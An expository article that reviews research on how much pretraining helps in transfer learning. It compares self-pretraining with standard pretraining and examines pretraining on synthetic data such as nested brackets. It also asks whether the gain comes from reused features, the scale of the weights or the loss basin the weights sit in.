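In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) pretrained Vision Transformer classifiers with 2.5 to 38 million weights on 5% to 100% of ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on similar fractions of four target datasets. The formula they fitted to the results adds separate terms for pretraining data, model size and fine-tuning data, and each term shrinks as a power of its own quantity.

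Because the terms are separate, more pretraining lowers the error by the same number of points whether the target dataset has 1,000 images or 100,000. That conflicts with the 2018 experiments on ImageNet transfer, where the advantage of pretraining shrank on several datasets as the number of target images grew. Language models don't behave additively either. When Liew and Kato compared formulas on their own runs, an additive one had 2.5 times the error of their best formula on code and 4.3 times on mathematics. Barnett's formula had 1.4 and 1.9 times the error. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) also reports that a formula multiplying the terms generalises better than one adding them.

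Some of the fitted values for images are also hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, the exponent for pretraining data is 10.1, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 on the other three datasets. At 10.1, doubling the pretraining data would shrink the pretraining-data term about 1,100-fold. Pretraining data probably made so little difference over the range tested that the fit couldn't determine the exponent. Two of the four target datasets are subsets of ImageNet, so the networks had probably already trained on many of the target images.

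The formula doesn't cover training from scratch, because its pretraining term becomes infinite when there is no pretraining data, so it can't be used to calculate how many target images pretraining replaces. For images, the direct comparisons on subsets of a dataset are still the better way to estimate this.

An engineer with a new task has to measure how much target data pretraining replaces. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the existing data to see whether collecting more is worthwhile. Measuring how much data pretraining replaces also requires a few from-scratch runs on different amounts of data, to compare with the fine-tuning results. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training strategies in a similar way, by converting each one's loss into the number of examples a reference method would need to match it.

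## Does the gain come from the extra data or from the pretraining task?

On many text-classification tasks, most of the gain from pretraining comes from the pretraining task rather than from extra data. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pretrained language models only on the target task's own training texts. These models did about as well as ones pretrained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Outside text still gave a clear advantage on some harder tasks, such as finding names or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

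### Separating the data from the task

A fine-tuned model differs from one trained from scratch in at least three ways. It has learned from more data, trained on a different task, such as filling in hidden words, and usually trained for longer in total. An ordinary comparison between the two measures the combined effect of these differences. Hernandez and colleagues express that effect as an amount of target data, but this choice of unit doesn't mean that extra data caused the gain.

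Self-pretraining uses no outside data. An engineer pretrains a network on the target task's training inputs without their labels, then fine-tunes it on the same inputs with labels. A network trained from scratch has the same examples, so if the self-pretrained network does better, the cause must be the pretraining task or the extra training time. If standard pretraining does better still, the most likely reason is its outside data.

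### Ten text datasets

Krishna and colleagues used ten datasets with between 27 megabytes and 1.4 gigabytes of training text. Most of their experiments used a small version of the language model ELECTRA, with 14 million weights. ELECTRA pretrains two networks. One fills in hidden words, and the other learns to tell which of the filled-in words are wrong. Only the second is fine-tuned.

For each dataset, one study trained ELECTRA from random weights, from weights pretrained on the dataset's own text, and from the public weights, which were pretrained on at least 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books. It also pretrained ELECTRA on a random sample of Wikipedia the same size as the dataset.

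| Dataset | From scratch | Wikipedia sample | Self-pretrained | Standard pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 91.75 | 93.51 | 94.34 | 93.72 |
| QQP (equivalent questions) | 82.93 | 89.16 | 90.66 | 90.34 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 97.83 | 98.35 | 98.49 | 98.53 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 65.49 | 78.64 | 78.39 | 82.29 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 63.75 | 65.52 | 67.04 | 66.95 |
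| PAWS (do two sentences mean the same?) | 50.00 | 97.42 | 97.53 | 97.30 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 98.59 | 99.18 | 99.22 | 99.11 |
| Discovery (linking words) | 17.00 | 22.47 | 22.38 | 24.55 |
| Yahoo Answers (topic) | 61.94 | 64.37 | 65.26 | 64.55 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 93.86 | 95.82 | 96.27 | 96.13 |

The scores are accuracies, except for Sentiment140, which uses a correlation, and Jigsaw, which uses AUC. AUC measures how well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones.

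Self-pretraining beat standard pretraining on seven of the ten datasets. Krishna and colleagues divide the gain from self-pretraining by the gain from standard pretraining on each dataset, and the ratio averages 103.7%. That average gives a lot of weight to tiny differences. On DBpedia, self-pretraining leads by only 0.11 points, but the ratio is 121%. Measured in points, the average gain is 8.6 from self-pretraining and 9.0 from standard pretraining, a ratio of about 96%.

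The averages don't show how much the results differ between PAWS and MNLI. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words, sometimes with different meanings. ELECTRA did no better than guessing when trained on the labels alone. Self-pretraining raised its score to 97.5%, and outside text didn't improve it further. On MNLI, self-pretraining added 12.9 points, but standard pretraining added another 3.9.

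MNLI seems to need more text of almost any kind, since a Wikipedia sample of the same size did as well as MNLI's own sentences. The same is true of Discovery, where the model picks the word or phrase that best links two sentences from 174 options. Both tasks depend on how many different words relate to one another, and a small body of text contains few examples of most of them.

Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with 110 million weights. This time they ran the standard pretraining themselves, for the same number of steps as the self-pretraining. Self-pretraining did better than standard pretraining on five datasets and produced more than 85% of the gain from standard pretraining on nine.

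But some of those percentages depend on very weak baselines. Trained from random weights, RoBERTa scored 31.8% on MNLI, which is no better than guessing among its three possible answers. Even after self-pretraining, it scored 75.1%, slightly below what GPT-1's network had reached from scratch. With a better-tuned baseline, the pretraining task would probably have looked less important on MNLI.

### What the models learn from so little text

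The benefit remains when pretraining and fine-tuning use different texts. Krishna and colleagues split four of the datasets in half, pretrained on one half, and fine-tuned on either the same half or the other. On QQP, accuracy was 84% to 85% after pretraining on the first half and 88% to 89% after pretraining on the second. Switching the half used for fine-tuning changed accuracy by only about half a point.

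Much of what the models learn is also useful for other tasks. ELECTRA pretrained only on the Yahoo questions and answers scored 79.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The public version scored 79.4, and a randomly initialised one scored 53.2. More text did not always lead to a higher score, since pretraining on 1.4 gigabytes of Amazon reviews gave 66.1 and pretraining on 27 megabytes of news gave 74.3.

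Models with similar accuracy may still have learned different things. When a self-pretrained model and a standard one were tested on MNLI, exactly one of them was right on 14.8% of the examples. For two models with the same pretraining, the figure was 6% to 7%.

Self-pretraining fell further behind standard pretraining when the task required more than choosing a label. On four such tasks, it produced 71% to 78% of the gain from standard pretraining for ELECTRA and 40% to 78% for RoBERTa. When the task was to find the answer to a question within a passage, ELECTRA scored 15.8 from scratch, 63.0 after self-pretraining and 76.0 after standard pretraining. RoBERTa's smallest share of the gain was on finding and classifying names, where the three scores were 63.7, 72.6 and 86.3.

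### Ruling out extra training time

A self-pretrained model trains for longer in total than one trained from scratch, which might explain its lead. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) tested this in *Never Train from Scratch* on Long Range Arena, six classification tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 symbols. The inputs include film reviews presented one character at a time, photographs presented one pixel at a time, and pictures in which the network has to trace a path.

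With no outside data, self-pretraining raised the average score of an ordinary transformer from 53.7 to 81.8. The 53.7 comes from a 2020 paper whose transformer did no better than chance on the task with the longest inputs. Amos and colleagues built a stronger baseline, with larger networks and a newer position encoding, that averaged 74.3 from scratch and 86.2 after self-pretraining. This 11.9-point gain is the better estimate of what the pretraining task adds, because the stronger baseline removes much of the 28-point gap.

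Amos and colleagues trained each from-scratch network until it stopped improving. By the end of most runs, training accuracy was almost perfect and validation accuracy had been flat for several epochs, which points to overfitting rather than too little training. In a few others, the training loss had stopped falling.

In another test, they fixed the total number of epochs, at 150 for the photographs and 30 for the reviews, and varied the share used for self-pretraining.

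| Share of epochs on self-pretraining | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, reviews | S4, photographs | S4, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 79.1 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| 40% | 85.0 | 90.6 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| 60% | 84.3 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 88.9 |

The transformer gained 9 to 12 points without any extra epochs, so training time can't be the main explanation. S4, a network designed to carry information across long sequences, gained at most 2 points on the reviews and nothing on the photographs. Self-pretraining apparently provides some of the same benefit as S4's design. A simpler relative of S4, without specially chosen starting weights, averaged 55.0 on four of the tasks when trained from scratch and 80.5 after self-pretraining.

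On ListOps, another of the tasks, self-pretraining raised accuracy from 36.4% to 59.8%. The network has to work out nested instructions such as "take the largest of these numbers". The gain is surprising because the numbers are random, so the network can rarely infer a hidden one from its surroundings. Perhaps it learned to track where each list opens and closes, since the brackets are more predictable than the numbers.

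### Small image collections

For images, the pretraining task affects how much data a network needs. In *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) pretrained Vision Transformers on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet, and on COCO. They kept the number of training steps constant, so they trained for 30,000 epochs on the smallest subset and 300 on the full dataset. They fine-tuned each network on iNaturalist 2019, a set of species photographs.

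| Pretraining task | 1% of ImageNet | 10% of ImageNet | All of ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict labels | 71.6 | 75.0 | 75.8 | not tested |
| DINO (match altered copies of an image) | 70.1 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| BEiT (fill in hidden patches) | 74.1 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| SplitMask (a variant of BEiT) | 74.8 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 76.3 |

When the pretraining task was to fill in hidden patches, about 13,000 photographs were nearly as useful as 1.28 million. Even with 1,000 photographs, one per class, SplitMask scored about 4 points higher than training from scratch. DINO depended much more on the amount of data, but it had the highest score in the table when it used all of ImageNet. The benefit of more data therefore depends on the pretraining task.

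BEiT normally learns to predict codes that a separate network assigns to image patches. That network was itself trained on a large outside dataset, so BEiT could have benefited indirectly from the extra data. El-Nouby and colleagues replaced the network with simple methods, including one that used random projections, and accuracy stayed between 75.0% and 75.3%, compared with 75.2% for the original.

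Self-pretraining also worked for object detection. A detector whose backbone was pretrained only on COCO images did better than detectors pretrained on ImageNet, whether with labels or with BEiT. The gain from hidden-patch pretraining in the 2021 and 2022 COCO detection experiments may therefore have little to do with ImageNet's images.

### Pretraining on data without natural content

Krishna and colleagues list earlier studies in which language models improved on text tasks after pretraining on music, computer code, meaningless symbols, or text with its words shuffled. Pretraining on text can also help with images. When Amos and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 70M, a small language model, on photographs presented pixel by pixel, it reached 67.4%, compared with 52.6% for the same network trained from random weights. Their transformer reached 86.0% after self-pretraining on the photographs,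 so relevant data still seems much better, although the two networks differed.

To test which kinds of artificial data help and why, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained language models briefly on sequences of brackets before ordinary training on web text. In the most useful sequences, every bracket that opens must later close, but pairs can cross, as in ([)]. To predict which brackets can close next, a network has to keep track of all those still open, however far back they opened. Predicting text requires similar tracking, for example when a long clause separates a verb from its subject.

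After an opening stage of about 30 million bracket tokens, a model with a billion weights matched the loss of an ordinary run while using a third fewer tokens in total (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion). In tests on a smaller model, an opening stage of brackets helped more than an equally long stage of additional web text. Random strings made the final loss worse, so the benefit didn't come from extra training steps alone.

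Hu and colleagues also generated sequences that matched the real bracket sequences in how often single brackets, pairs and triples occurred, but ignored the rule about closing them. These helped less than the real ones. Sequences that simply repeated themselves didn't help the model learn web text, which suggests that the model benefits from keeping track of several unfinished items at once.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of simple rules, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates, or merging two lists. After a brief first stage of these exercises, a language model with about 124 million weights reached its usual loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the mathematics problems it otherwise needed. The exercises added at most 0.6% to the number of training tokens.

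The savings were smaller in a larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, trained on more data. It needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and their training runs short by current standards. If the exercises mainly give a model a head start, the savings may shrink further in longer runs.

Pretraining on different rules produced different skills. In one test, a small transformer had to find the value paired with a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. It scored 11% when trained from random weights and 98% when first pretrained on nested brackets. Shuffling the symbols in the pretraining sequences lowered scores on such tests to roughly the from-scratch level. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so a better overall scale for the weights can't explain the improvement.

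### Brackets and fractals for image networks

Bracket sequences can also help a network classify photographs. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a Vision Transformer sequences of nested brackets in place of image patches, hid half of the closing brackets, and trained it to fill them in. This stage took 1% of the training budget. Adding it before ordinary training on photographs raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2% on ImageNet and from 68.5% to 72.0% on CIFAR-100.

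The network could also match its usual ImageNet accuracy with 28% fewer image examples, a reduction of 108 million. ImageNet contains far fewer images than that, so the reduction comes from making fewer passes through the same images. This shortens training, but an engineer would still have to collect and label just as many photographs.

Part of this gain doesn't require any pretraining data. Shinnick and colleagues also wrote a simple pattern directly into the starting weights, which raised ImageNet accuracy to 78.7%. Pretraining on the bracket sequences gave higher accuracy than this, by about half a point on ImageNet and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

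Evidence on pretraining with fractals, images generated by repeating a mathematical rule, is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which pretraining on altered copies of a single fractal image matched ImageNet pretraining after fine-tuning. Shinnick and colleagues found that a short stage of pretraining on fractal images improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered accuracy on the other five datasets, including by 3.9 points on CIFAR-100. However, they used only as many fractals as bracket sequences, and reset the layer that processes image patches before training on photographs. This probably put the fractals at a disadvantage, because that layer may hold some of what a network learns from images.

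### Random computation

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) went further and generated data without choosing a rule. A string of random characters contains nothing to learn, because no character helps to predict another. Bloem passed such strings through neural networks with random weights, which produced repeated and partly predictable patterns. Passing the results through more random networks added further structure. Bloem then trained a transformer to predict the next character in about 20 million of these strings.

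When Bloem fine-tuned the transformer on Wikipedia text or Linux source code, it reached a given accuracy about a million training sequences sooner than a network trained from random weights. Both networks ended with similar results. At a higher learning rate, they converged to exactly the same value, though training was sometimes unstable.

For a single task, pretraining on 20 million artificial sequences to avoid training on one million real ones takes more computation than it saves. It could still be worthwhile if many engineers reused the same pretrained network, or if real data were scarce. The result also shows that a network can learn faster without reaching better final accuracy, since Bloem's pretraining clearly improved only the speed of learning.

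### What still has to come from outside

Artificial data can teach a network to copy, sort or keep track of open brackets, but not that Lisbon is a city. Self-pretraining can teach such facts only if the target data contain them. This may be why self-pretrained RoBERTa got only 40% of the gain from standard pretraining on finding names in text, a task that is easier if the network has already seen the names. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' artificial exercises improved scores on two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense by less than a point each.

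Rare skills have the same limit. If a collection of customer complaints includes three in Portuguese, no pretraining task can teach a model much Portuguese from them. Krishna and colleagues do not dismiss knowledge from outside text. They cite GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020 that could do many tasks without fine-tuning, as clear evidence that such knowledge transfers. Their experiments used small models and a modest collection of outside text, so they can't show how much today's far larger collections add.

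Self-pretraining also needs a reasonable amount of target data. The smallest of the ten classification datasets contained 27 megabytes of text, far more than an engineer with 100 labelled reviews would have. Dai and Le had already found this with the short reviews in Rotten Tomatoes, where pretraining helped only after they added outside reviews.

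## What in the pretrained weights does the work?

When pretraining raises accuracy a lot, most of the gain comes from features that the target task can reuse, such as detectors for edges, fur or wheels. Training is faster partly because pretraining leaves the weights in each layer at a suitable size, which helps gradient descent even after an experimenter has scrambled the weights and destroyed the features. Pretrained weights also lie close to a broad region of low loss, but the main experiments don't show how much accuracy this position adds beyond what the features explain.

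### Copying a network layer by layer

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested whether features carry over from one task to another. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, to create two similar tasks with no classes in common. They then trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. The network trained on B reached 62.5% accuracy on B's 500 classes, the baseline for the comparison.

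They then copied the early layers of a trained network into a new one, gave the other layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. They varied the number of copied layers from one to seven. They froze the copied layers in some runs and trained them along with the rest in others. As a control, they also copied layers from the network already trained on B.

| Source of the copied layers | Copied layers frozen | Copied layers fine-tuned |
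|---|---|---|
| B, the same task (control) | No loss with 1 or 2 layers, a drop with 3 to 6 (worst at 4 and 5), almost none with 7 | About the same as the baseline |
| A, the other half | Almost no loss with 1 or 2 layers, a slight drop with 3, a larger one with 4 to 7 | 1.6% above the baseline on average |

The control separates two reasons why frozen layers might do badly. Features copied from B can't be too specialised for B, so the control network's drop at the middle layers must have another cause. Yosinski and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation, in which layers that train together come to depend on one another's exact features. When random layers replace the upper ones, gradient descent doesn't find a combination that works as well. The problem almost disappears with six or seven copied layers, probably because the one or two remaining layers are easy to relearn.

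Any further drop in the networks copied from A comes from specialisation. Broken co-adaptation causes most of the loss with three to five copied layers, and specialised features cause most of it with six or seven. The first two layers transfer almost perfectly. The first layer contains mainly colour blobs and Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. Image networks learn both from almost any collection of natural photographs.

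Fine-tuning the copied layers removed both problems and left a gain over the baseline that averaged 1.6% across all depths and 2.1% with at least five copied layers. The extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because the fine-tuned control trained for just as long and still scored 1.4% lower on average. Surprisingly, some gain survived 450,000 further training steps on 645,000 images, though it was small, as one would expect with so much target data.

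Yosinski and colleagues also made the two halves as different as they could, putting 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 classes of natural things in the other. With seven layers copied and frozen, accuracy fell by about 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. A random split puts some cats and some vehicles in both halves, so even the later layers remain useful.

Features from the dissimilar half still outperformed random ones. Networks with three or more frozen layers of random weights scored close to chance, although Yosinski and colleagues warn that better settings might have raised their scores.

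Transfer between two datasets can also work better in one direction than the other. In *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018) froze layers trained on the CIFAR photographs and reused them to read house numbers, then did the reverse. The CIFAR layers transferred better, even though the house-number dataset had about 13 times as many training images. Distinguishing ten digits evidently requires a narrower set of features than distinguishing animals and vehicles.

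### Medical images as a hard case for feature reuse

If pretraining works by supplying features, it should help less when the target images look nothing like the source. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues tested this in *Transfusion* (2019) with about 250,000 retinal photographs. The task was to find diabetic eye disease serious enough to need referral to a specialist. The signs can be tiny red dots, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually has one large subject.

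They trained two standard networks and four small ones they designed, called CBR networks, which are plain stacks of four or five convolutional layers. The scores are AUCs, the percentage chance that the network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Network | Weights | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4 | 96.7 |
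| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 million | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 95.8 | 95.8 |

Pretraining made almost no difference with this much data. The small networks came within a point of the large ones, although they had done far worse on ImageNet.

Results on 223,000 chest X-rays were more mixed. For ResNet-50, pretraining changed the AUC for each of five conditions by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, mostly within the variation between runs. But in the four small networks, it improved detection of fluid in the lungs by 1 to 5 points.

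With only 5,000 retinal images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2 to 94.6. The two larger CBR networks, which are smaller than ResNet-50, scored 93.6 from scratch and gained at most 0.3 points from pretraining. Raghu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helped ResNet-50 mainly because the network was too large for the data. That is partly right, since switching from ResNet-50 to one of these CBR networks gained 1.4 points without pretraining. But the pretrained ResNet-50 scored highest, one point above any network trained from scratch.

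Raghu and colleagues used standard settings without tuning them for each network. Later comparisons on medical images found larger gains from pretraining on some datasets, usually those that were smaller or closer to ImageNet.

### Keeping the scale and destroying the features

Pretraining did make the networks learn faster, even where it barely changed their final scores. To find out whether this required features, Raghu and colleagues devised a starting point they called "Mean Var". For each layer, they calculated the mean μ and variance σ² of the pretrained weights. They then drew every weight in that layer independently from a normal distribution:

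w ~ N(μ, σ²).

The new layer's weights are about the same size as the pretrained ones but randomly arranged. An edge detector needs positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so the random arrangement leaves no edge detectors.

The size of the weights matters because errors in scale compound from layer to layer. If each of 50 layers enlarged a signal by 10%, the final signal would be about 117 times as large as the input. If each layer shrank it by 10%, about half a percent would remain. Gradients pass back through the same weights and can grow or shrink in the same way.

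Mean Var initialization clearly sped up ResNet-50's training on the retinal images and on four of the five chest conditions. The effect was weaker in the small networks, where errors compound through fewer layers. Mean Var also improved accuracy when data were limited.

| Retinal training images | From scratch | Mean Var | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | not tested | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
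| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, scale alone produced 1.1 points of the 1.5-point gain. With 50,000, scale produced about half of a much smaller gain. By 100,000, the differences were too small to interpret.

Raghu and colleagues also tried shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer and sampling new weights from the full set of pretrained values. Training was about as fast as with Mean Var, and no faster, even though both methods preserve the exact distribution of the weights as well as its mean and variance. Any further gain in speed therefore probably has to come from the relationships among the weights, which encode the features.

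They measured the remaining contribution of features by copying pretrained weights up to a certain depth, starting the later layers from random weights, and counting the steps the network needed to reach an AUC of 91. Copying the first layer saved the most steps, and each later group of layers saved fewer. The network still matched full pretraining in speed and accuracy when they halved the width of the later layers and started those layers from random weights.

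The first layer's contribution didn't require pretraining. When Raghu and colleagues set that layer's weights to Gabor filters generated from a mathematical formula, the network learned as fast as one with a pretrained first layer. This is still feature reuse, but the features are simple enough to specify without training.

Co-adaptation caused no problems in these networks. With the early layers frozen, the networks performed equally well whether the later layers started from pretrained or random weights. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the later layers have to change so much for a medical task that their original fit with the early layers no longer matters.

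A trained network's similarity to its starting point can be a misleading measure of feature reuse. The early layers of ResNet-50 hardly changed during training even when they started from random weights, because the network had more capacity than it needed. The small CBR network changed much more and lost some of its pretrained edge detectors.

### Scale explains least where pretraining helps most

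Retinal and chest images are an unusual test because both datasets are large and look very different from ImageNet. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, testing the same three starting points on five medical datasets, with five runs each. They searched for suitable learning rates and used a higher one for the random start. The table shows results for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a small Vision Transformer, DeiT-S.

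| Target (number of images) | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, scale only | ResNet-50, pretrained | DeiT-S, random | DeiT-S, scale only | DeiT-S, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas (3,662) | 84.5 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 89.4 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | 91.9 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 94.9 |
| Skin lesions (25,331) | 66.4 | 63.5 | 79.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 79.6 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 79.2 |
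| Lymph node tissue (327,680) | 94.8 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 92.1 | 91.6 | 96.2 |

The measures differ between datasets, but all are multiplied by 100 and higher is better.

The scale of the pretrained weights accounts for almost all of ResNet-50's gain on lymph node tissue, but that gain is only 1.2 points. On skin lesions, where pretraining adds 13.1 points, keeping only the scale makes the network slightly worse than a random start. For DeiT-S, scale never provides more than a fifth of the gain. A Vision Transformer has little knowledge of images built into its architecture, so destroying the learned features hurts it more than it hurts ResNet-50.

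Some language results suggest a larger role for the scale of the weights. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) pretrained a small version of the language model T5 on artificial exercises, such as copying a list without its repeats. Networks initialized using only the mean and spread of each group of the resulting weights got, on average, 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on text.

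Much of that benefit came from a single number, the scale by which T5's normalisation layers multiply their outputs. It normally starts at 1.0, but pretraining on the artificial exercises had reduced it to below 0.4 in most of the layers that feed attention, the part of a transformer that relates one word to another. Setting it to 0.2 there, with all other weights random, raised the score for summarising news from 18.9 to 28.2, compared with 35.8 for ordinary pretraining.

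The contribution of scale therefore depends on the task and on how badly scaled the random start was. In a test of answering questions about a passage, the same change raised the score from 16.0 to 28.2, and the best value tested, 0.4, raised it to 36.3. Ordinary pretraining reached 77.4. Better scaling makes a network easier to train, but it can't supply knowledge of what words mean.

An experiment that varied the pretraining labels supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on the object photographs of Caltech-101 and fine-tuned it on Webcam, a small set of pictures of everyday objects. The fine-tuned network clearly did better than one trained from scratch. Pretraining gave no benefit when the network instead learned to name the colour of the upper part of each Caltech-101 photograph.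 Both pretrained networks had learned from the same photographs, and training presumably left both with workable weight sizes, so the useful difference was in what they had learned to detect.

### Scrambled pictures

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020, *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*) changed the target images instead of the weights to separate features from other benefits. The images were ordinary photographs, clip art and quick hand-drawn doodles, with 345 object categories and 50,000 training images in each style. They cut each image into square blocks, ranging from the whole image down to single pixels, and shuffled the blocks. In the most extreme version, they also moved each pixel's red, green and blue values to different places. On these images, they compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet with one trained from scratch.

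Both networks became less accurate as the blocks shrank. On photographs and clip art, the pretrained network's relative lead shrank too, as one would expect if that lead came from recognising fur or wheels. On doodles, the lead showed no such pattern. Doodles look so unlike photographs that ImageNet's features may not have helped much even when the pictures were intact.

Training speed, by contrast, stayed fairly steady across block sizes for the pretrained network but fell drastically as the blocks shrank for the one trained from scratch. Features can't explain this difference, because no edges or shapes remain when every pixel moves.

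Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the extra speed to low-level statistics, meaning the range of pixel values, which shuffling doesn't change. Better-scaled weights could explain it equally well, since they would also speed up training on scrambled images. The experiment didn't include a Mean Var start, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either would mean that part of the speed gain doesn't depend on features.

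Neyshabur and colleagues also found that the gains in fine-tuning speed and accuracy come from different stages of pretraining. They saved copies of the network during ImageNet training and fine-tuned each one. The gain in speed levelled off after about 10 epochs of pretraining, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60. Workable weight sizes and simple edge detectors probably form early, while the features that distinguish categories take longer.

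However, more pretraining isn't always better. Liu and colleagues pretrained a network on photographs of food and fine-tuned it on birds. Accuracy on birds rose with the first epochs of food training and then fell, while accuracy on food kept improving. In the later epochs, the network presumably learned distinctions between dishes that didn't help with birds.

### Where fine-tuned networks end up

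The third explanation is that pretraining gives the network a better starting point. If every possible setting of the network's weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground, gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. Pretraining might help by placing that start above a good valley.

Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of networks from the same pretrained weights and trained other pairs from random weights. They then measured the straight-line distance between the two networks in each pair.

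| Target | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from scratch | Fine-tuned network and its pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Doodles | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

The fine-tuned networks ended up closer together, as expected from their shared starting point, but they also moved partly in the same direction. Two clip-art networks each travelled 157 units and ended 178 units apart. If their directions had been unrelated, they would have ended about 222 units apart (157 times the square root of 2).

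Their features were also similar. Neyshabur and colleagues measured similarity on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). Two networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays scored between 0.16 and 0.82, depending on the layer. Two networks trained from scratch scored below 0.05 in every layer, although both could do the task.

Shared mistakes are weaker evidence, and a poor guide to whether two networks work in the same way. Neyshabur and colleagues report that two fine-tuned networks disagree less about which images they get wrong. On clip art, exactly one of the pair was wrong on 1,203 test images, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned networks also made far fewer mistakes. Of the images that at least one network got wrong, both got 72% wrong in the fine-tuned pair and 77% in the from-scratch pair. On chest X-rays, this proportion was 2 to 6 percentage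 points higher for the fine-tuned pairs, depending on the disease.

### Straight lines between solutions

A more direct test of position is to mix the weights of two trained networks. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ are their weights, the mixtures are

Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂,

with λ running from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two originals. Neyshabur and colleagues tested networks along this line without training them further.

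Accuracy stayed high along the whole straight line between two fine-tuned networks, and some mixtures of the two did slightly better than either network. Between two networks trained from scratch, accuracy collapsed in the middle. The accompanying rise in loss is called a barrier. Two solutions with no barrier between them are in the same loss basin, a region where straight lines between good solutions stay at low loss. For photographs, the error rate inside the basin averaged 21.1%, and networks in it differed from that by no more than about 0.4 points on average.

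The basin even extended across tasks. All three picture styles have the same 345 categories, so Neyshabur and colleagues could interpolate between the weights of a network fine-tuned on clip art and those of one fine-tuned on photographs. Accuracy rose midway between the two.

A shared starting point doesn't explain this by itself. As a control, Neyshabur and colleagues trained two networks from identical random weights. The barrier between them was still large, though slightly lower than between networks that started from different random weights.

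This is probably because two networks trained from random weights can learn the same features in different places, so averaging their weights may mix a wheel detector with a fur detector and produce neither. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights inherit the same detectors in the same places, so their average still works. If this explanation is right, the shared basin is largely a consequence of feature reuse and shouldn't count as a separate source of accuracy.

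### Flatter minima

Position could still matter if the region around the pretrained weights is unusually flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Many researchers expect flat solutions to work better on new data because the loss on new examples is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift changes the loss much less in a flat region than in a steep, narrow one.

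Liu and colleagues measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in the directions where it curves most. The 20 largest were much smaller for fine-tuned networks than for networks trained from scratch. Networks fine-tuned on different datasets also stayed close to the pretrained weights, while networks that started from different weights ended far apart even when trained on the same dataset.

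They propose that fine-tuned networks do well on new data because their weights stay in the flat region around the pretrained weights, and report that test error is roughly proportional to how far the weights move. The numbers fit this only loosely. The distance moved, adjusted for the number of training examples, was 0.9 for Webcam (0.5% error), 2.4 for bird species (21.0%) and 3.7 for car models (14.0%), so the weights moved farther for cars than for birds even though the error was lower.

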